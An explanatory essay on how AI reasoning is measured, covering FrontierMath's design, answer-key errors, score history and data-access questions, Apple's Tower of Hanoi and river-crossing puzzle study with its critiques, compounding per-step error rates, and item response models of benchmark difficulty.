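According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program. The marking software runs that program and compares its output with the answer key, but nobody marks the reasoning.

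This works only if guesses fail, so most answers are large whole numbers or complicated exact expressions, and an estimate that is 1% off gets no credit. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a Tier 4 contributor recalls that each answer had to be an exact number of at least about 20 digits.

### What the three ratings mean

Problem writers rated each Tier 1–3 problem from 1 to 5 for background knowledge, creativity and precision. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* discusses a public problem that helps show how these qualities differ. The problem concerns stack-sorting, a procedure that partly sorts a list of numbers.

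The procedure takes the numbers from left to right and puts each on top of a pile. Before adding a number, it moves any smaller numbers from the top of the pile to the output. At the end, it moves the rest of the pile to the output, starting from the top. The list 2, 3, 1 comes out as 2, 1, 3, which still has one descent (a smaller number right after a larger one).

Three numbers can start in six orders, and only 2, 3, 1 leaves a descent, so the average is 1/6. An exact formula, which Epoch AI traces to Defant (2020), gives the average for longer lists. For a list of *n* − 1 numbers, the average number of descents plus one is:

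*n* × (3 − 1/0! − 1/1! − 1/2! − … − 1/*n*!)

With three numbers, *n* is 4 and the formula gives 7/6, which is correct. As *n* grows, the part in brackets approaches 3 − *e*, or 0.281718171540… The problem originally contained a misprint. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the right answer to the misprinted version as 281718171540, the first twelve decimals of 3 − *e*.

Background knowledge here means recognizing the procedure and knowing the formula. A model that doesn't know the formula needs creativity to derive it. Precision means getting from the formula to the answer without an error, since an answer with one wrong digit earns no credit.

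Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model that reasons at length, sometimes recalled the formula. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and guessing the pattern. This method can work quickly here. Adding one to the average and dividing by *n* gives 1/3, 7/24 and 17/60 for lists of two, three and four numbers. The fractions fall by 1/24 and then 1/120, which are 1/4! and 1/5!, so anyone who spots the factorials can write down the limit without proving anything. Epoch AI says it designs the real problems to resist this method, and that this problem is easier than it intends even for the lower tiers.

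### Recalled theorems and new ideas

Epoch AI found that Deep Think's success had a correlation of −0.24 with the ratings for precision, −0.22 with those for background and −0.09 with those for creativity, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation. Most other models showed the same pattern. Epoch AI concluded that Deep Think had advanced mainly by knowing more mathematics and applying it more accurately.

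All three correlations are weak. With about 300 problems, chance alone could move each by roughly 0.1 in either direction, so creativity may matter as much as the other two. The writers also rated their own problems, without a general scale that defines each level of demand. Many of the problems later turned out to contain errors, which would have weakened any real correlation.

As with the medical labels, a problem's rating doesn't determine how a particular model will solve it, because a model can use knowledge in place of creativity. One contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on had never appeared in print, but a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended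 work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

### Scores from launch to saturation

On Tiers 1–3, the best single-run score rose from under 2% in late 2024 to 29% in October 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in early 2026. Tier 4 started later and rose faster:

| Model | Date | Problem set | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Mid-2025 | Original | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Autumn 2025 | Original | 10% |
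| GPT-5 Pro | Autumn 2025 | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Early 2026 | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | Original | 38% |
| AI co-mathematician | May 2026 | Original | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The o4-mini score comes from AI World, which also reports that most leading models scored 0% at the time. Vellum takes the 97.6% from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. That figure is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems left in the corrected Tier 4.

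The testing conditions also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they increasingly ran out. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the paper on the Google system in the table, reports that the system worked with no limit on model calls or tokens. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 when Epoch AI tested it in July 2025, but network and server errors affected eight of its 48 attempts, and most such attempts counted as wrong.

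The scaffold may matter even more. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini with access to Python, while Epoch AI's setup got 11% from the same model. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power. The two also used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

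Epoch AI originally estimated that about 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human checks, the final figure was 42%.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

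Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical and says that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives Tier 4 scores for two systems before and after the correction. AI co-mathematician rose from 48% (23 of 48 problems) to about 76% (31 of 41), and GPT-5.5 rose from 35% to 72.5%. AI co-mathematician's gain of eight solved problems could have come entirely from the twelve corrected problems.

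GPT-5.5 went from 17 solved problems to about 29. To gain twelve from the corrections alone, it would have had to solve every corrected problem and repeat all its earlier successes. Differences in settings or luck probably contributed, especially since the later score has a seven-point margin of error. Even so, much of the apparent progress on Tier 4 between May and June 2026 came from corrections to the test.

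Faulty problems explain far less of the low scores in 2025. If no answer to a faulty problem could earn the point, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4 was 62%. o4-mini's score of 6% then means it solved only about 10% of the sound problems (6/62).

### Repeated attempts

A model that fails a problem once may still be able to solve it. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 attempted the 290 unpublished Tier 1–3 problems 32 times each:

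| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

A lucky guess is very unlikely on FrontierMath, unlike on a multiple-choice test, where 32 guesses per question would find most answers. Even one success therefore suggests that the model can sometimes find a working method, so the extra 49 problems are mostly ones that GPT-5 could solve, but not reliably.

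Epoch AI treats such a problem as a chain of steps. If there are ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If the chance per step rises to 95%, it succeeds 60% of the time. A score can therefore rise from near zero to 60% because the model has become more reliable at steps it could already do.

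Epoch AI then pooled these attempts with runs of other models. Together they had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that further attempts would not raise this above 70% and that, after allowing for faulty problems, about 20% of the benchmark was probably too hard for the models of the time.

The correction undermines that estimate, which assumed errors in at most 10% of problems. If 43% of problems were faulty and couldn't earn a point, only about 57% were solvable, so models may already have solved nearly every sound problem at least once. But they may also have passed some faulty ones, for instance by making the same mistake as the answer key, in which case some sound problems remained unsolved. Epoch AI had also given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and all of them failed, as they would if the answer keys were wrong.

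### Eleven attempts at one problem

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki examined eleven attempts at a Tier 4 problem he had written, which asks for an exact sum over a family of algebraic objects. GPT-5.4 solved it once. Naskręcki divided the official solution into seven steps and recorded how many attempts found each one.

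| Step | Found fully | Found partly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a simpler structure in the objects | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Compute a key number that describes them | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Recognize that they belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Derive a set of related objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Express the count using the related objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Work out which cases meet the conditions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
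| Use a symmetry to simplify the final sum | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Every attempt at least partly found the first two steps, so missing those opening facts can't explain the ten failures. Most failed attempts also included part of the later argument but left it incomplete. Naskręcki considers the symmetry the main obstacle and a different kind of insight from the earlier steps. But his descriptions leave out the mathematics to keep the problem secret, so readers can't check which steps follow from known theorems and which need a new idea.

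The step counts are also approximate. Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the total scores for the ten failed attempts don't match the step marks.

All ten wrong answers received the same mark. Three were estimates 6.4% to 6.8% too high, two were zero and five were programs that gave wrong results. In the successful attempt, the model also submitted a program, which it hadn't been able to run for the case in question, and called its answer "our best guess". It had found all seven steps but had not proved the result.

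### Did the early scores measure reasoning?

*Thinking Machines* (2025) says FrontierMath problems require deep, multi-step reasoning that brute force and shortcuts can't replace. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions how far even hard benchmarks of this kind test mathematical reasoning, because a final answer doesn't show how a model reached it.

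Because the problems are unpublished, most models are unlikely to have recalled the solutions. Some models also solved problems the way the problem writers had intended. Jonathan Novak, who wrote a Tier 4 problem that Deep Think solved, called its approach "identical to what I had in mind". But he added that essentially the same argument solves a large class of problems that includes his, so Deep Think may have applied a familiar method to a new case. The Decoder reports that mathematicians who reviewed GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions were mostly positive, although some found parts of the explanations imprecise.

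A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, as one olympiad problem shows. The task is to find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of ten tries, each time with completely wrong reasoning. The problem was already public, so the model may have remembered the answer. FrontierMath's long answers make accidental success much less likely, but a model could still find a pattern in small cases and answer correctly without proving it.

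Human results also suggest that a low score can reflect missing background knowledge. In a competition at MIT, about 40 strong undergraduates and experts worked in teams on 23 of the Tier 1–3 problems and scored 19% on average, according to Digital Applied. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the eight teams together solved about 35% of the problems. People who reason well can evidently fail most of these problems, and teams may have solved different problems because they knew different fields.

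Results with web search support the same conclusion, though less clearly. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system in Epoch AI's pooled results did. Epoch AI thinks search explains this, because some problems require adapting obscure mathematical results. Deep Think could also search, but it solved only two such problems. ChatGPT Agent had 16 runs and Deep Think had one, so extra attempts may explain part of the difference.

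### OpenAI's access

OpenAI has all the unpublished Tier 1–3 problems from the original set, with solutions to 237 of the 290. It also has 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions. *Thinking Machines* reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Several contributors said they hadn't known about OpenAI's funding or access.

If OpenAI's models had learned the shared solutions, they should do better on those problems than on the ones Epoch AI withheld:

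| Model and tier | Shared with OpenAI | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Both models did better on the withheld problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the withheld problems in Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI found that neither difference was statistically significant for that model. The withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier or contain fewer errors, so the comparison can't rule out some benefit from access to the other problems.

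Anthropic has no such access, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, so a model can do very well without it. Access could only have raised OpenAI's scores, so it can't explain why models scored so low in 2025.

### Success on open problems

Solving an open research problem is better evidence against recall, because no solution exists to memorize. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from a separate collection of unsolved problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could then solve it at least some of the time.

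*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a harder test of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so guessing a pattern earns no credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, compared with 97.6% on Tier 4.

The gap doesn't mean that the model guessed its Tier 4 answers. Bloom chose the conjectures partly for their difficulty, and no mathematician or AI system had yet settled any of them, so the selection was much stricter than Tier 4's. But a high Tier 4 score clearly doesn't mean that a model can do most mathematical research.

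### What changed between the low score and the high one

GPT-6 Astra and the models of 2025 differ in what they know, how well they reason and how reliably they carry out long calculations. They were also tested on different versions of the problems, often with different token limits and tools. The rise from 6% to 97.6% reflects all of these changes, so it can't show which one had limited the earlier models' scores.

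Some of the rise came from problems that no model had solved before. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's record run, the best single run had solved nine Tier 4 problems, and all runs together had solved 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four new ones, for a total of 15, so new problems account for four of the six it gained over the previous best run. Better reliability alone is a less natural explanation for those four, although a model can also solve a new problem because it has become reliable enough to finish it or because it knows one more theorem.

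Researchers could investigate the early failures by rerunning o4-mini on the corrected problems with the current token limit, then giving it the theorem each solution depends on. If it still failed, they could supply the later steps one at a time, as Naskręcki's breakdown would allow, to find where it got stuck. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

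## Tower of Hanoi and river crossing: failure at greater complexity

FrontierMath's early scores couldn't show whether missing knowledge, long solutions or hard steps had stopped the models. A puzzle that comes in many sizes allows a cleaner test, because the rules stay the same while the solution gets longer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave four such puzzles to models that reason at length before they answer. They concluded that these models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain level of complexity. Critics replied that the test itself caused much of the failure.

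### The four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *N* discs, the player moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the *N* − 1 back on top of it. If *M*(*N*) is the number of moves:

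*M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1

One disc takes one move, so two take 3, three take 7 and *N* take 2*ᴺ* − 1.

In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

| Puzzle | Size *N* | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Discs | 2*ᴺ* − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
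| Checker Jumping (two colours of checkers swap sides) | Checkers of each colour | (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves | Around 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Actor–agent pairs | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks) | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with *N* | By 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator played out the submitted moves. It accepted legal solutions of any length, but a single illegal move failed the attempt.

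### Why the team chose puzzles

The team distrusted mathematics benchmarks because of contamination. On the AIME, a US mathematics competition, people did better in 2025 than in 2024, but models did worse. One explanation is that some of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

The puzzle prompts state every rule, so a missing fact can't easily explain a failure, as it could on Humanity's Last Exam. The puzzles' size is also adjustable, which avoids a weakness of the automata experiment, where the new problems were also larger than the published ones.

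The puzzles don't rule out recall, though. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues accept that its solution is probably in the models' training data. They also suggest that models do worse on River Crossing because large examples of it are rare on the web.

### Three ranges of performance

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero.

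With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time but almost never solved it with eight. The models used more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had usually used only part of their token allowance.

Shojaee and colleagues next added a solution algorithm to the prompt for two of the puzzles, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The team concluded that the models struggle both to devise logical steps and to carry them out.

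This is a fair reading for the Tower of Hanoi, because the supplied algorithm determines every move. It is weaker for Checker Jumping, where the supplied algorithm is a search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still had to find the solution.

### How small errors add up

A model that makes rare, random errors will also fail suddenly as discs are added. As with the list of parcels, if errors are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is its accuracy per move, *p*, raised to the number of moves, which is 2*ᴺ* − 1 for *N* discs. The table gives that chance for three levels of accuracy.

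| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Near 0 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Near 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success, because the player has to move the smaller stack twice. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 88% with seven discs to 2% with twelve, although it is no worse at any single move. This decline looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of discs, but it is smooth when plotted against the number of moves.

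Some of Apple's results closely fit a constant error rate per move. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles and none with nine discs. A constant accuracy of about 99.3% per move would produce 18.2% at eight discs and about 3% at nine. A model with a 3% chance of solving each puzzle would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time, so constant accuracy per move could explain R1's fall to zero.

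Claude's results don't fit a constant error rate per move. Its first error on eight discs typically came around move 50. If half of its attempts had failed by then at a constant rate, it would have solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 65% of the time (0.5 to the power 31/50), but it solved that puzzle almost every time. Claude must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle. With twelve discs, it also sometimes failed before move 50, though it had got past move 100 with ten.

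In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling of tokens caused the collapse. They set R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose its most probable next token. It still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine. But the most probable token can still be wrong, so the result doesn't rule out an accumulation of small errors.

### Output limits and unfinished lists

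*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised the best-known objections. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that models ran out of room for their answers or chose not to list every move. In one informal replication, a model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The marking would count this as a failure even if the model could have continued correctly.

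The output limit matters only for the largest puzzles. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens, so a full solution for *N* discs needs roughly 10 × (2*ᴺ* − 1) tokens. Eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, but thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000 allowed. An early draft of Lawsen's comment calculated that models would reach the limit with far fewer discs, because it assumed that they wrote out the complete list of moves at every step of their reasoning. Lawsen corrected this and acknowledges that most models collapsed well before the limit.

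Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than twelve discs and pointed out that the first wrong move usually comes early, about 10% of the way through a ten-disc solution. This is also good evidence against Lawsen's other explanation. A model that could continue the pattern but stopped writing would leave a short list of correct moves, whereas these lists contained mistakes.

Two replications support Apple on this point. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude and DeepSeek models up to 30,000 tokens. The models still collapsed by eight discs, even though no response reached the limit. However, each result comes from a single run.

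Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials per size, it consistently failed from about eight discs. Short answers avoid the output limit, but the model must still get all 255 moves right to solve eight discs, so errors can still add up.

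### River crossings that nobody can solve

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. Apple used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs and a three-person boat for larger puzzles, some of which have no solution.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, citing earlier mathematical work, state that at most three pairs can cross with a boat that holds two people, at most five with a boat that holds three, and any number with a boat that holds four. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same limits from its own check, which covered up to ten pairs for the four-person boat. Every Apple puzzle with six or more pairs was therefore impossible.

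These items were broken because they had no solution. The simulator accepted only a list of moves that got everyone across, so even a model that correctly replied "this is impossible" would have scored 0%. Lawsen says that models lost points for such replies but doesn't quote any.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs but kept their conclusion, because most of the models they tested had already failed with three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and the models typically went wrong around the fourth.

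In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given the two-pair river-crossing puzzle. Apple's prompt illustrates the answer format with a five-move example that happens to be a correct solution to this puzzle. The model rejected several legal moves as illegal, then submitted a different solution that broke the rules. Neither the length of the solution nor an output limit explains a failure like this.

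But not all reasoning models of the time had this weakness. Using nearly the same prompts, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the two- and three-pair puzzles with little trouble. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four.

### Many steps and hard steps

The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, repeating until everyone is across. No actor is ever without their agent, so the rule can't be broken. Each round trip moves one pair across, and *N* pairs need 2*N* − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. A solver who notices this pattern only has to repeat it and keep track of the names.

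With five pairs and a boat for three, two complete pairs don't fit, so that method fails. Few sequences of crossings are safe, and the solver has to search for one. Gemini did worst on this puzzle, which is much shorter, and used the most tokens on it.

The number of moves alone is a poor measure of a task's complexity. Some researchers use human working time instead, but that measures something different. Lawsen contrasts the Tower of Hanoi, where each move takes almost no thought, with Blocks World, where finding the shortest solution is computationally hard. The original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any legal one. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest.

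### Answering with a program

Lawsen also tested the models without requiring them to list every move. The prompt asked for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote correct programs with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable percentages.

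The models evidently had the method, so their failures on long lists of moves don't show that they couldn't find a solution. But a correct program isn't good evidence of reasoning either, because the recursive solution appears in many textbooks and a model could write it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues use this argument to defend their ban on tools. They compare a model that uses code to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand.

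The Lua test mostly measures whether a model can recall or derive the method. The move list also measures whether the model can apply the method hundreds of times without an error.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning because it gives the model the whole plan and all the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

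If accuracy per step is constant, the number of steps a model can complete with a chance *s* of making no mistake is:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model has an even chance of completing a task of *H* steps when *H* is 69 at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An accuracy gain that would barely show on an ordinary benchmark can therefore make the tasks a model can complete ten times as long.

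Accuracy fell as the task went on. When answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes dropped below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to vary the share of errors in the model's earlier answers. The model made more errors as that share rose. Even with an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the largest models hardly declined.

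This "self-conditioning" would explain why errors per move could rise in long puzzles. However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, and Apple's most striking failures came from reasoning models. The models Apple tested wrote the whole solution in one response rather than over many turns, so the effect may still matter in their case.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions each model could do in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5 needed about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini about 99.8%. The comparison with the Tower of Hanoi is loose, because a model can add numbers in separate groups but has to make the puzzle's moves in order.

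### A million moves without an error

If the plan is known and each move is easy, a system that catches occasional slips should be able to solve very large puzzles. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, with a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi that takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length.

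Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the request until one answer led every other by three votes.

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and wrong answers always agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes is:

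1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

If each answer is 99.9% accurate, a system that accepts the first answer for every move has practically no chance of finishing a million moves without an error. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. These figures assume that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this assumption by running the same 10,000 moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. The full run then solved the puzzle without error.

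They also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added discs. So a move in a 20-disc puzzle is no harder than a move in a small one when the model has the strategy and the current position. The extra errors on Apple's larger puzzles must have come from something else, such as choosing a strategy or keeping track of the position through a long response.

Taking one move at a time isn't enough by itself. Su and colleagues also had models move one disc per request, with software that reported each new position and blocked illegal moves. The models did worse than when they wrote the full solution, and they often got stuck in loops. Unlike Meyerson and colleagues, Su and colleagues supplied no strategy, used no voting and kept the full history of moves in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

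*LEAD* (2026) separates two of the possible causes of failure by giving the model the best strategy and requiring it to write the new position after every move. A wrong move then counts as an error in choosing moves, and a wrong position after a correct move as an error in tracking the position.

### Newer models

Later models got further, but unevenly. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. GPT-5 Pro failed there but solved all six levels of a logic puzzle that most of the other models failed from the third level on. On River Crossing, only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable.

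Their "collapse" category covers any response without a complete solution in the required format. This would include a response in which the model declined to list every move, so Lawsen's objection applies here too.

Utsho and colleagues argue that real reasoning should decline gradually as puzzles grow, and that a sudden drop points to pattern matching. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the same *p* to the power 2*ᴺ* − 1, contradicts this because it predicts a sudden drop for any solver with a small, constant error rate, however the solver chooses its moves.

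Newer models show the same weakness on other long tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on logic circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, Sol solved all ten of the shallowest circuits and Opus solved six. Both collapsed on deeper circuits, although every request on those circuits ran to completion. When the models could write and run code, both solved all ten shallow circuits, and most of the collapse on deeper ones disappeared.

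## Measuring the complexity of each task

In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of discs determines the length of the solution, so Shojaee and colleagues could see at what solution length the models began to fail. Most benchmarks have no such measure, and a single percentage score averages over items of very different complexity.

### Two ways to score 30%

A model could average 30% on two 100-item tests in different ways. It might always solve 30 easy items on Test A and never solve the 70 hard ones, but have a 30% chance of solving each item on Test B.

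| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 30% | 30% |
| Items solved at least once in four tries | 30 | About 76 |
| Items solved on all four tries | 30 | About 1 |

Someone could rely on the model for the easy items in Test A but would gain nothing by having it retry the rest. On Test B, the model can solve every item but none of them reliably. Anyone who can recognize a correct answer could get about three-quarters of the items solved by letting the model try each one four times.

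Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5 attempted software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The item response model

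An item response model replaces the single average with an estimate of how hard each item is. In its basic form, the probability that a model solves an item is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability and *d* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The expression exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

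If ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 attempts an item with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5. Then −*a*(*θ* − *d*) is 1.5, exp(1.5) is about 4.48, and *P* is 1/5.48, or 18%.

The formula also shows how scores on the two invented tests would change with a better model. Let *a* be 1 and the original model's ability be 0. Every item in Test B then has a difficulty of 0.85. For Test A, suppose the easy items have a difficulty of −6 and the hard items 6, so the model almost always solves the easy ones and almost never solves the hard ones.

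| Ability | Score on Test A | Score on Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 31% | 76% |
| 4 | 38% | 96% |
| 6 | 65% | 99% |
| 8 | 92% | Nearly 100% |

The same steady improvement looks like stagnation followed by a breakthrough on Test A, and like a breakthrough followed by stagnation on Test B. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the general point that a small increase in a benchmark score can correspond to a large increase in capability, or the reverse.

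An item response model doesn't fully solve this problem, because its scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so an ability of 4 has meaning only relative to the items and models in the data.

### Why difficulty doesn't reveal the cause

Researchers usually estimate *θ* and *d* together from a table of which models solved which items. An item that nearly every model fails gets a high difficulty, whatever the reason for the failures.

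In Humanity's Last Exam, the question about the hummingbird's bone depends on an obscure fact, the one about the random process on reasoning, and the one about the rarest noble gas on a disputed answer key. If the same models failed all three, the questions would still have the same estimated difficulty.

Discrimination can help identify broken items, since strong models may fail an item with a wrong answer key as often as weak ones do. But it can't separate missing knowledge from poor reasoning if newer models both know more and reason better.

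Difficulty also depends on the conditions of the test. Web search eliminated most of GPT-4o's failures on SimpleQA, so the estimated difficulty of the same questions would be much lower for models with search.

### Separating ability from size

Researchers can look for causes without rereading the items by estimating several abilities for each model instead of one. Factor analysis, a method psychologists use on human test results, finds a small number of hidden quantities that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. If scores on logic puzzles move together but separately from scores on trivia, the puzzles probably share an ability that trivia doesn't require.

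Language models' scores on nearly everything rise together, partly because larger models tend to do better. In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025, made public in February 2026), Kearns tries to remove the effect of size with a "structured capabilities model", a statistical model that treats size as an influence on abilities rather than as an ability.

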